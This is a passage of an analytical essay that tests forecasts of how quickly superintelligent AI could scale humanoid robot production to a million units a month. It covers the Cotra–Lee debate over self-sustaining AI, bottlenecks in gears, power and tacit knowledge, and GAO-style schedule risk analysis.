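Asterisk's debate is about a more distant goal, AI that could maintain and expand itself if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

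Lee mainly argues that physical products take longer to spread than their prototypes suggest. He visited the company Starship, whose small delivery robots already worked well on a university campus. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits slowed their spread. A humanoid robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be worth using, and he thinks the time needed to fix such problems is much harder to predict than production growth.

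He also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needs. If every worker in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take decades to restart the fabs, because much of what the workers know was never written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on those skills, and that more capable AI could learn an unfamiliar job by reading, doing it badly at first and improving by trial and error.

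Cotra's second reply concedes part of Lee's point, that trial and error takes time. An AI that learned more from each attempt would need fewer attempts, but it would still have to wait for each one to finish. In the chain above, better planning could cut robot testing from three rounds to one and halve both periods of raising output. That would shorten the central case from 45 months to 36. At that point, the wait for power would limit the schedule, and securing power sooner would cut it to 33 months.

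Planning can remove a step if it produces a design that doesn't need it. For example, the simpler humanoid doesn't need the second generation of gear plants. A defender of a fast scenario should therefore say which step the AI makes unnecessary and what replaces it, because a tester can't put "the AI will find a way" in the table.

Lee's objections apply more to full self-sufficiency than to making a million robots a month, because *AI 2027* keeps human workers in the factories during 2028. He accepts that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. His point about repairs does apply to the robots themselves, which is a reason to allow more than one round of tests.

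### Reporting the result

A range from October 2029 to July 2035 reflects the uncertainty but is hard to use, because the early date assumes that every step goes well and the late date assumes that every step goes badly. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US government's auditors, recommends a schedule risk analysis. A computer draws a duration for each step from its likely range, works out the finishing date, and repeats this many times. The share of runs that finish by a given date is the level of confidence in that date.

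If the durations vary independently and each central value is the most likely, a rough calculation puts the middle 80% of outcomes between about 47 and 63 months, so the chain would finish between late 2031 and early 2033. It finishes within the central estimate of 45 months only about one time in 20, because most steps can overrun by more than they can finish early and the first plants have to wait for the last of their five requirements.

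That range is too narrow because the durations are not independent. Superhuman planning would shorten most steps together if it works as well as its defenders expect, but most would stay long if it falls short. A tester could run the simulation separately for each assumption about planning instead of averaging the two.

GAO also notes that unreasonably high slack may be a sign of a missing dependency. The nine months of slack for chips is worth checking for this, because it assumes that robot makers can outbid AI companies for existing production.

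A useful report states the start date, the target, the assumptions and the critical path along with the range. For this chain, it could read:

If superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and governments waive permits, production of humanoids with today's gears reaches a million a month between late 2029 and mid-2035. The most likely range is late 2031 to early 2033 if superhuman planning doesn't bring a large gain. Gear plants determine the central date, and a robot with a third as many precision gears would make it about 15 months earlier.

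Stating the start date lets readers update the result when AI forecasts change. The AI Futures Project's newer scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless governments intervene. If it arrived in mid-2030, the central case would end in April 2034. The chain might be shorter by then, because gear makers already plan to quadruple their output by 2030 and would then need to expand sixfold instead of twelvefold.
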